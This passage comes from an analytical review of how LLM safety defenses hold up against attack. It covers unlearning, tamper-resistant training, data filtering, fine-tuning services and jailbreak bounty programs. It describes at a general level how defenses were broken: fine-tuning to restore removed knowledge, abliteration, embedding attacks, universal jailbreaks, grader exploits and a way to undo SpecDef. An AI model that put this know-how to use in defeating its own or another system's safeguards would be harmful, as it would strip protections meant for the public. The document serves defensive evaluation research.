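A tripwire can be enough for a closed service if customers can't avoid setting it off. Deeb and Roger concede this, writing that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires. They recommend that researchers state whether a method is meant to remove information or to make it harder to reach. If the WMDP paper had described RMU as a tripwire, the attacks by Łucki and colleagues would have done little to contradict it.

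But RMU also has trouble within its own threat model. Scale AI red-teamers, using only a chat window, jailbroke a model trained with RMU, although Deeb and Roger note that it had resisted many automated attacks. This result counts more heavily against the claim for closed models than any attack on the weights. If people can extract dangerous knowledge from an unlearned model by chatting with it, then the claim that a jailbroken model has none to reveal is false.

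Most researchers still test unlearning by asking the model questions. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that answers to held-out questions are a good enough sign of what the model still knows. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which compares a new method with RMU, measures forgetting by accuracy on the WMDP questions, a test RMU passed in 2024.

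### Fine-tuning services

To fine-tune a closed model, a customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy on its own computers, and the customer uses that copy through the API. The customer never sees the weights but can influence how they change. This is usually classified as black-box access, yet it allows a limited version of a fine-tuning attack, which otherwise requires white-box access.

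The order in which the developer applies its safeguards then matters. Li and colleagues assumed that the provider would apply unlearning after the customer's training. Their own fine-tuning experiment and the attacks by Łucki and colleagues used the opposite order, and the defense failed. If a provider applied unlearning once and then sold fine-tuning, a customer could restore most of the knowledge with a few harmless biology texts, which a filter for dangerous training data would not be designed to reject.

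Unlearning again after each customer's training would be safer, but the provider would have to repeat it for every private copy. RMU's effect on virology suggests that it would also damage what a legitimate biology company had paid to add. For professionals, Li and colleagues suggest that the provider instead check customers' identities and give approved ones the full model.

Casper and colleagues point out that several studies have used fine-tuning services to make models unsafe, and that developers still lack a reliable way to detect harmful training data that a customer has disguised. But the provider still chooses the training method and the number of steps, can screen the finished model's answers, and can close the account. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning when outsiders test them. That resistance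 is almost useless on a downloaded model, but it could help if a provider caps each job below that number. Some defenses did well against the 64-step attack in *TAMPERBENCH*.

### The case for testing beyond the deployment

The developer of a closed model may later publish its weights, or someone may steal them, and a safeguard that depended on secrecy would then fail everywhere at once. Other developers may also release capable open models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their work would not address the risk if open models caught up.

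Attacks on the weights may also help predict how a model will do against prompts that nobody has tried yet, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues for capability testing. Fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights can show whether a capability is still present, whatever prompt might bring it out. To check this, researchers need to compare many models with different defenses and see whether the ones easiest to tamper with also fail most often against a separate set of prompts.

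The results from Łucki and colleagues offer a very small test of whether tampering with models' weights predicts which model a prompt attack will affect most. Fine-tuning, removing directions and deleting weights all restored the most accuracy in the RMU model, less in the refusal-trained DPO model and least in the NPO model. The text prefix attack produced the same order, so the tampering results would have predicted correctly. The evidence is weak because it covers three models, the prefix attack itself used the weights, and the NPO and DPO models had lost some general ability, which may have lowered the accuracy that an attack could restore.

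Reading answers off the internal values gave a different order, with RMU appearing the most secure of the three instead of the least. This method resembles the probing test that had reassured Li and colleagues, and it only reads the model, whereas the other attacks change how the model runs. Access to the weights therefore isn't enough to make a test informative, and an evaluator who picks a weak white-box test can be more misled than one who only tries prompts. Embedding attacks also predict little, because the strongest version succeeded against every model.

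### The case against

The main objection to requiring complete resistance to tampering is that no defense achieves it. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer who sets this requirement will reject every safeguard, including those that stop most real attackers on a closed service.

Developers may also learn little about their own product from such a test. The risk from a chatbot depends on what its users can type, how well the filters work and how quickly the company notices abuse. Successful abliteration of an internal copy changes none of these. Testing also takes effort that could go into text attacks. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method takes more effort than running a benchmark, since it requires fine-tuning with a search over settings.

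Evaluators can meet part of the first objection by reporting how much an attack recovers and how much work it takes, instead of a pass or a fail. NPO kept more of its protection than RMU but lost some general ability, which is useful to know when choosing between them. The amount of work is less informative for a downloaded model because, as Casper and colleagues note, even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

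The second objection holds for a plain chat product, where a successful edit to the weights shouldn't count as breaking the defense. It is much weaker if the company also sells fine-tuning, plans to release the weights, or tells the public that the model no longer has certain knowledge.

### Measuring the model without its safeguards

A developer of an open model can avoid the dispute over whether safeguards last by assuming they will fail and measuring what the model can do without them. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards the safety gap. They estimate those capabilities by multiplying the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions by the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. A model with 70% accuracy scores 7% if it answers 10% of the requests and 66.5% if it answers 95%. The measure is crude, since a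 model that knows nothing and agrees to everything would score 25% by guessing.

"The Safety Gap Toolkit" measures how much a model's dangerous capabilities increase when its safeguards are removed. The paper describes removing the safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models by abliteration and by fine-tuning on as few as 51 harmful examples. The gap in dangerous capabilities grew with the size of the model, because larger models contain more knowledge. The paper reports finding no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

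Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than the ones in most papers on tamper resistance.

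They first trained the model with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including those in the WMDP biology and chemistry sets. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

The biology results show that a test of the intact model can reveal little about what it can do after the training. The release version scored zero on written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline, though it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and led by one point on that one. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio,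 the two were about equal. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The model already complied with cybersecurity requests, and most of its failures came from using time and tools poorly. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored 0% without hints.

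Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. Gpt-oss itself may have looked safer because they used fairly simple tools and did not try to restore the hazardous biology they had removed from its original training data.

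Under this approach, safeguards don't have to last if the model is not too dangerous without them. The approach can't justify releasing a model whose worst case is above the threshold, because that release would be safe only if the safeguards lasted. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and they called for methods that prevent harmful fine-tuning, citing TAR as an example. They also warned against judging each release only by what it adds to existing models, since many small additions could together reach a dangerous level. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

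## What developers count as a jailbreak of a deployed system

A company that offers a model only through its own service usually writes the rules for testing it. The company chooses the questions, decides how detailed a harmful answer has to be to count, grades the results and pays the people who succeed. These choices amount to a threat model, so disputes about closed products are mostly over the rules of the test and who gets to apply them.

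### Why Anthropic chose universal jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic researchers designed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One reads what the user sends. The other estimates, after each token of Claude's answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

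The name refers to a constitution, here a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the example that Claude may provide recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes many sample requests and answers for each category, and the developers translate them or rewrite them to imitate known jailbreaks. The classifiers train on these samples, so the developers can cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining.

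Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. They define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and obtains highly detailed, specific harmful information. They had in mind an attacker who wants to carry out a complex scientific process but lacks expert knowledge, and who therefore can't check whether an answer is correct, needs help with nearly every step, and needs exact instructions. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to this attacker, but a universal one in effect removes the safeguards.

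The paper illustrates the argument with a simple model that treats the process as a series of steps. It gives the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful participant in Anthropic's own test, so the chance of getting full detail on all of ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues present this only as an illustration, because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. The result also depends on the attacker, since a trained chemist who is missing a single step would get it 60% of the time.

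### The invited test

Anthropic ran its first test through HackerOne, a company that organizes bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They knew how the system was built and could use any technique to get a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report.

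An automated grader compared each answer with answers from a model that had no safety training. An answer passed if its score for harmful detail was at least half that model's. Participants learned which answers had passed, and for most of the program they could then try once more.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and none passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

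The test was harder to pass than the definition implies. A jailbreak that worked on nine questions out of ten would arguably cover the "vast majority", but the test would not count it as universal. If Anthropic had required only seven questions, nine reports would have passed at half the detail, though none at full detail. The full-detail result is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants were paid for reaching half the detail and had no reason to go further. However, many high-scoring reports exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that scored points without being especially useful.

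The number of hours participants spent is also uncertain. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is close to the low end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues calibrated the estimate on participants' self-reports and say this may make it too high.

The version that people attacked refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a commercial chatbot. An improved version, built to block chemical-weapons content, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The bounty participants never attacked this version, so the results from human attackers and the evidence of practicality come from different systems.

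One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that a fault in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is a fair way to measure a classifier, but a customer of the service would still have received the harmful text. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore holds for the classifiers but not for the deployed system. Sharma and colleagues disclose the fault in a footnote and recommend testing the deployment as well as the classifiers.

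### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants moved up a level each time they got an answer. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, with more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work.

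No one passed all eight levels of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another participant's jailbreak borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions and relied on the participant supplying part of one answer. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four shared $55,000.

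Both winners with several jailbreaks had detailed answers to all eight questions, which is what Anthropic's imagined attacker wants. The paper had allowed for this by adding up each participant's results across all their reports. Separate jailbreaks are still less dangerous in some ways, since an attacker with a ninth question might have to find another jailbreak, and a single method is easier to share. But counting one universal jailbreak instead of four complete sets of answers makes the system look stronger than it was against these participants.

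On the first day, the news site TestingCatalog posted on X that it had passed all eight levels. According to Anthropic's account of the results, nobody did so before the sixth day. The account doesn't address the post or explain why such a pass would not count.

The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that running the grader again would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic regraded the submissions of two participants who had stopped just short of the last level, so the errors probably did not change the number of winners.

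Anthropic reasonably points out that the demonstration was easier for attackers than real misuse would be. The grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could investigate suspicious users and patch weaknesses. Judged by attacker effort, 3,700 hours for one universal jailbreak is a respectable result, but that total includes the hours of everyone who failed, and Anthropic did not report how long the winning team worked.

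Anthropic kept the demanding criterion for the next version of the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,700 hours of red teaming in which success meant getting answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives.

### How OpenAI's rules differ

OpenAI also pays for universal jailbreaks but defines them more narrowly. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions in a chat with no earlier messages. A month later, in its bounty rules for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) added that the prompt must not set off its moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private program.

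| Program | Questions | Full success | Other results that earned money | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited test | 10 | One jailbreak, at least half of an unprotected model's detail on every question | Payment scaled to the number of questions answered | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | 8 | One jailbreak, detailed answers to every question | $10,000 for passing every level by any jailbreaks | $20,000 |
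| OpenAI, July 2025 | 10 | One prompt in a clean chat | $10,000 for several prompts that together answer every question | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | 10 | The same, without setting off moderation | The same | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | 5 | The same, without setting off moderation | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | $25,000 |

Anthropic's definition covers a strategy, which an attacker may carry out over several messages. OpenAI asks for one prompt, so an attacker who needs a long conversation would apparently not qualify for the top prize. The people who broke several published defenses needed long conversations.

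The moderation rule narrows the definition further. It makes sense as a description of the product, because OpenAI can ban an account that its moderation system flags. But if the flag comes after the answer, an attacker can obtain every answer before being banned, and under this rule the attack still does not count as a full success.

The number of questions also matters. A jailbreak that works on each question with probability 0.8, independently of the others, would pass a ten-question test 11% of the time and a five-question test 33% of the time. "No universal jailbreak found" is therefore a stronger result with five questions than with ten, if the questions are equally hard and the testers equally good. Outsiders can't easily check either condition, since OpenAI's participants sign a nondisclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers and findings.

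### What a universal criterion leaves unmeasured

Companies have a good reason not to count narrower jailbreaks as failures. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them. A test that counted any harmful answer as a failure would fail every product, so it would not separate good defenses from poor ones. The strongest embedding attacks have the same limitation.

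The drawback of the universal criterion is that it gives only a yes or no answer, and very different results count as a "no." In Anthropic's invited test, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. A system that gave everyone answers to the easy questions but never answered the hardest one would have no universal jailbreak. Whether that is safe depends on which questions the attacker needs answered, so Sharma and colleagues recommend picking questions that real attackers would have to ask.

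The argument for the criterion also assumes a novice working through a long process, which does not fit every danger. In computer security, an expert attacker may need only one working method of breaking into widely used software. A narrow jailbreak that produces that method once could do more damage than a universal one that produces only routine advice.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A narrow jailbreak caused the most consequential dispute of this kind. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for a small group of approved security organizations, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

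The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic called this a "narrow, non-universal" potential jailbreak and argued that if the government recalled models across the industry on such grounds, it would halt nearly all new releases.

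Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped pioneer bug bounties, went further. She said she was the only outside expert to have read the report, and Techzine's *'Fix this code'* quotes her as saying that no jailbreak had occurred, because the model had done standard defensive work. More than a hundred security specialists asked the government to lift the restrictions. Officials disagreed, and one accused Anthropic of having known that a jailbreak could occur, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which drew on reporting by Axios. Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, so the public knows the government's case mostly from secondhand reports.

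Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. This is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about the safeguards, because it doesn't show what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities.

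Anthropic and Moussouris also disagree slightly about what happened. Anthropic accepts that the technique bypassed its safeguards, but explains that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into this margin, narrow if it unlocks a specific harmful behavior, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Under the strict rule from Carlini and colleagues, the Amazon report does not break Anthropic's claim, which was only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that other jailbreaks would exist.

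Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Counting only universal jailbreaks may also have hidden progress toward one. *Anthropic Pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After a US Government Directive*, a post on a personal website, says Anthropic noted at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made early progress toward a universal jailbreak. If so, "none found" was true but left out information a regulator would want.

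### Grading severity, and who does the grading

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and combines scores for four qualities:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
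- how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

Universality is now one of four scores, and developers can raise the final level if a single output is dangerous enough by itself. This answers much of the objection about narrow jailbreaks. But if the first score is zero, grading stops and the finding counts as informational. Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon report would probably count as informational.

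Measuring a jailbreak's gain over existing tools makes sense for estimating harm, but it makes the rating depend on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in 2021 would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The fourth score has a similar effect. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on it, so the same hole would rate higher if its finder posted it online. The scale therefore measures present danger and can't be used to measure how well the safeguards work.

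Outside testers object more to who applies the scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that developers grade reports themselves, often by rubrics nobody else can see, and have an incentive to understate how serious the jailbreaks are. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so they have a professional interest in the rules. They support Anthropic's draft and praise the company's new reporting program for Fable 5, which anyone can join without signing a nondisclosure agreement, though it pays nothing. They contrast it with Anthropic's program for chemical and biological jailbreaks, where participants can't publish even resolved findings without consent.

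Some companies don't count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published rubrics, appeals to independent experts and eventually an outside body that grades reports for every developer.

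FAR.AI's own leaderboard still requires a jailbreak to be universal, but it reports an estimated cost instead of whether one exists. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the two models that withstood the attacks had no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while the weakest domain of Grok 4.5 was jailbroken for $24. These estimates depend on which attacks FAR.AI tried. A few days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from one of those two models, GPT-5.6 Sol.

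## How claims and threat models changed after breaks

Researchers who publish a defense have already put their claim in writing, whereas a company can change the rules before its next jailbreak test. When other teams broke their methods, some researchers left the claim unchanged, as the circuit-breaker team did with its embedding figures. Others narrowed the claim, trained against the new attack, applied the defense at an earlier stage of building the model, or tried to work out the limits of any defense of this kind.

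### How TAR's claims shrank

TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and its paper changed most visibly. The table compares an early version of the paper with the later one, whose abstract Tamirisa and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that the safeguards survive, according to the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
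| Example of the attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Number of fine-tuning attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Jailbreaks through the prompt | Not mentioned in the threat model | Outside the threat model |
| Average biosecurity accuracy after the attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| What the results demonstrate | "tamper-resistance is a tractable problem" | "progress on tamper-resistance is possible" |

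In an appendix, Tamirisa and colleagues explain the changes and credit Qi and colleagues. The software that shuffled the attacker's data had overridden the chosen seeds, so the tests used only orders that had already appeared in the defense's training. After fixing this, they ran one 1,000-step attack five times, each time with a different order. The attacker's error stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five runs, but after that the runs differed. The revised results average three runs of each attack.

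The 500-step figure therefore marks the point where the defense becomes unreliable. Tamirisa and colleagues show how a developer might delay that point. When they lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64, the finished model resisted attacks for longer each time. They stopped at 64 to keep the amount of computation manageable.

The early version introduced the work as a study of attacks that modify weights, so readers might have assumed that prompts were out of scope. But its threat model did not exclude them, so the team had no stated exclusion to cite in response to the chat-format result from Qi and colleagues. In the revised version, the team treats that result as a real vulnerability.

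The later version also warns that innocent users who fine-tune a TAR model on data containing even some of the hazardous material may end up with a model that performs poorly at everything. Fine-tuning on harmless data seems safe. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity-safeguarded model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

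### Training against the attack that worked

The most direct response to a successful attack is to train against it, and Tamirisa and colleagues had done this before outsiders tested TAR. Earlier drafts of the method failed against an attacker who fine-tuned the model on ordinary text and then on biosecurity text. They added a 64-step version of this attack to the training simulations, and average accuracy after two 500-step attacks of this kind fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, close to guessing.

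The patch also helped against attacks it was not aimed at. Average accuracy after attack fell from 44.9% to 35.2% across all 26 attacks, and from about 44% to 36% across the 24 that the patch did not target. This is some evidence that training against one attack also protects against others, although most of the attacks in the suite resembled one another. The patch did not protect against the gentler learning-rate schedule that Qi and colleagues tried later.

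Other teams have made the same choice. Kuo and colleagues trained models against abliteration, the Meta-SecAlign team helped build a successor trained on stronger prompt injections, and Anthropic trained a classifier on the technique in the Amazon report. In each case the developers lowered the success rate of the attack they trained against, but that is weak evidence of how well the defense would resist a new one.

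### Filtering the training data

Most of the broken defenses tried to suppress something the model had already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent a language model from learning it. They removed text on dual-use biology, which could be used for medicine or weapons, from the data before training the model from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. A program first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove, using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the stronger version of the filter, they skipped the classifier and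 removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training data.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests, and they resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. By the researchers' estimate, this was more than ten times what the other safeguards they compared withstood, which were circuit breakers alone and circuit breakers combined with a form of adversarial training. They left out TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train, and because Qi and colleagues, among others, had found weaknesses in it.

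The main limit, according to the abstract, is that a filtered model can still use the dangerous knowledge it lacks if someone supplies it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no tested combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it documents to work from. Such an attacker is plausible, since OpenAI's own worst-case test of gpt-oss included web browsing.

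Filtering has other drawbacks that a safeguard added later doesn't have. Only a developer training a new model can use it. The models in the study were small and had no chat training, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a leading chatbot. Dropping every document with two suspicious terms must also remove some legitimate medical research, though a test of unrelated abilities wouldn't show the loss.

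### What slower training can achieve

RepNoise's developers went back to the mathematics. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat resistance to fine-tuning as a matter of how many steps the attacker needs. For ordinary gradient descent, the basic training method, that number grows as

k ≥ (L·‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

θ₀ is the released weights, θ* is the weights the attacker is aiming for, and ε is how close the attacker wants to get to a point where further training changes nothing. L measures curvature, or how abruptly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. When L is large, only tiny steps are safe, because larger ones overshoot and wreck the model.

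A defender can change two things in the formula, the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ and the curvature L. Increasing the distance has not worked, since a pretrained model already starts close to good solutions for most tasks. Trapping the attacker in a spot where training stalls is no better, because such spots are rare, hard to find and fairly easy to escape. Rosati and colleagues proved that the curvature depends on how strongly the model's weight matrices stretch their inputs, so a defender can raise it by editing the weights.

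Their method, SpecDef, takes a weight matrix θ = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the amounts of stretching, and multiplies the largest of them by a constant α to get Σ̃. It then adds a layer that reverses the change:

(UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ)·(UΣ̃Vᵀ) = UΣVᵀ = θ

The model gives the same answers as before, apart from rounding errors, but training it becomes unstable. With α at 10,000, trying to restore biosecurity knowledge in a Llama model ruined the model within about ten steps at all five learning rates. Scores on general tests moved by a point or less even when α was a billion.

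An attacker who knows about the change can undo it, most simply by multiplying the two matrices back together, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. They also proved that an attacker can reduce the excess stretching to its k-th root by splitting each altered layer into k layers, which would work against a better-hidden version too. An α of one million becomes 1,000 with one extra layer and 100 with two. In their test on a single altered layer, 1,000 still prevented training but 100 did not. When they altered every layer of a small model, the attacker needed a model about 4 times larger for an α of 100,000 and 10 times larger for 10 million. The attacker's model therefore had to grow only about two and a half times to counter a hundredfold increase in α, which takes the defender no extra effort.

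Rosati and colleagues conclude that a defense that works only by slowing training can't secure a model against a determined attacker. Their proof depends on some assumptions about the network and concerns defenses that act through the size of the weights. It doesn't obviously cover data filtering, where the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

RepNoise was meant to stop deliberate attackers, but the same group's later SpecDef paper separates a "safety regime", in which people remove safeguards by accident, from a "security regime" with deliberate attackers, and recommends slowing training only in the first. The paper acknowledges that SpecDef has a serious drawback even there, because it blocks all fine-tuning, so the ordinary users it protects from accidents couldn't adapt the model to their own work either.

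The paper also makes an unusually direct comparison of older defenses. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each model on biosecurity material until it answered more than 60% of the WMDP questions correctly. The table gives the average number of steps this took at three learning rates. "Not reached" means the model was still below 60% at step 510, where the runs appear to have ended.

| Model | Accuracy before | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
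|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1% | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, stronger filter | 40.8% | Not tested | Not reached | 126 |

The attacker picks the learning rate, so the last column matters most. Circuit breakers, RMU and RepNoise added 13 to 23 steps to the attack, partly because the defended models started from a lower score. TAR did better, but 66 steps is far short of "hundreds". This TAR model was built on Llama-3.1, while Tamirisa and colleagues used Llama-3, so the result doesn't directly contradict their measurements. It does suggest that the 500-step figure depends on the details of the model and the attack.

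The figure of 126 for the filtered model is harder to reconcile with the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two teams may have used quite different training texts. Multiple-choice scores can also mislead, because models can find shortcuts to the answers. O'Brien and colleagues put together a special set of WMDP questions for this reason, and a filtered model that scores 40.8% before any attack is probably using some shortcuts. Still, the gap is large, and I would want another team to test the filtered models before relying on the 10,000 figure.

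### When "out of scope" is a fair reply

The strict rule from Carlini and colleagues determines whether an attack counts as a break. Four further tests help judge whether the defenders' reply is fair.

- Did the defenders state the limit before the break, and as prominently as the claim?
- Could the attacker they had in mind carry out the attack?
- Does the defended model still do better than the undefended one under the same attack?
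- Does the result help predict how attacks within the threat model will go?

An abstract can't list every attack, but limits that a reader would not expect from a headline term such as "attack-agnostic" or "tamper-resistant" belong near that term. O'Brien and colleagues did this by reporting the problem with supplied documents in the same abstract as the 10,000-step result.

A defense can be worth using even when attacks on it often succeed, provided they succeed much more often without it, but the comparison with the undefended model has to include any loss of general ability. An attack that no customer could run can still matter to defenders if it helps predict the success of attacks that customers could run.

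The answers in the next table are an editorial judgment based on the published results, and none of the teams made them.

| Defense and disputed attack | Limit stated early and prominently? | Could the intended attacker do it? | Still better than no defense? | Predicts in-scope attacks? | Is "out of scope" fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, embedding attack | Partly | Only with the weights | No | Hardly | For a closed service, yes, but not for the published embedding figures |
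| Circuit breakers, long conversations | In the limitations section, under a much broader claim | Yes | Slightly | Partly | No |
| RepNoise, reshuffled training data | No | Yes | Barely | The attack is in scope | No |
| TAR, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning | No, the 500-step budget came later | Yes | It takes longer to break but is a weaker model | In scope under the early claim | No |
| TAR, abliteration | Partly | Yes | Yes, by an uncertain margin | Unknown | Partly |
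| SEAM, abliteration | Partly | Only with the weights | Barely | Probably not | Only for a hosted fine-tuning service |
| RMU, fine-tuning a downloaded copy | Yes, with a test that showed the failure | No, unless customers can fine-tune after the unlearning | Barely | Somewhat | Yes, except for the claim that the knowledge is gone |

The reply is strongest for RMU, because Li and colleagues reported that RMU failed their own test on open weights. It doesn't cover their claim that the knowledge is gone, or the red-teamers who got past RMU through a chat window. For SEAM, the strength of the reply depends on whether the developer publishes the weights.

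Some of these answers are open to reasonable disagreement. The circuit-breaker team might say that a limitations section is the right place to state a single-turn limit, and many researchers would agree. Some entries in the column on undefended models also have little evidence behind them, notably those based on the ten-request conversation test and the retrained copies of TAR and SEAM. There is hardly any evidence on prediction.

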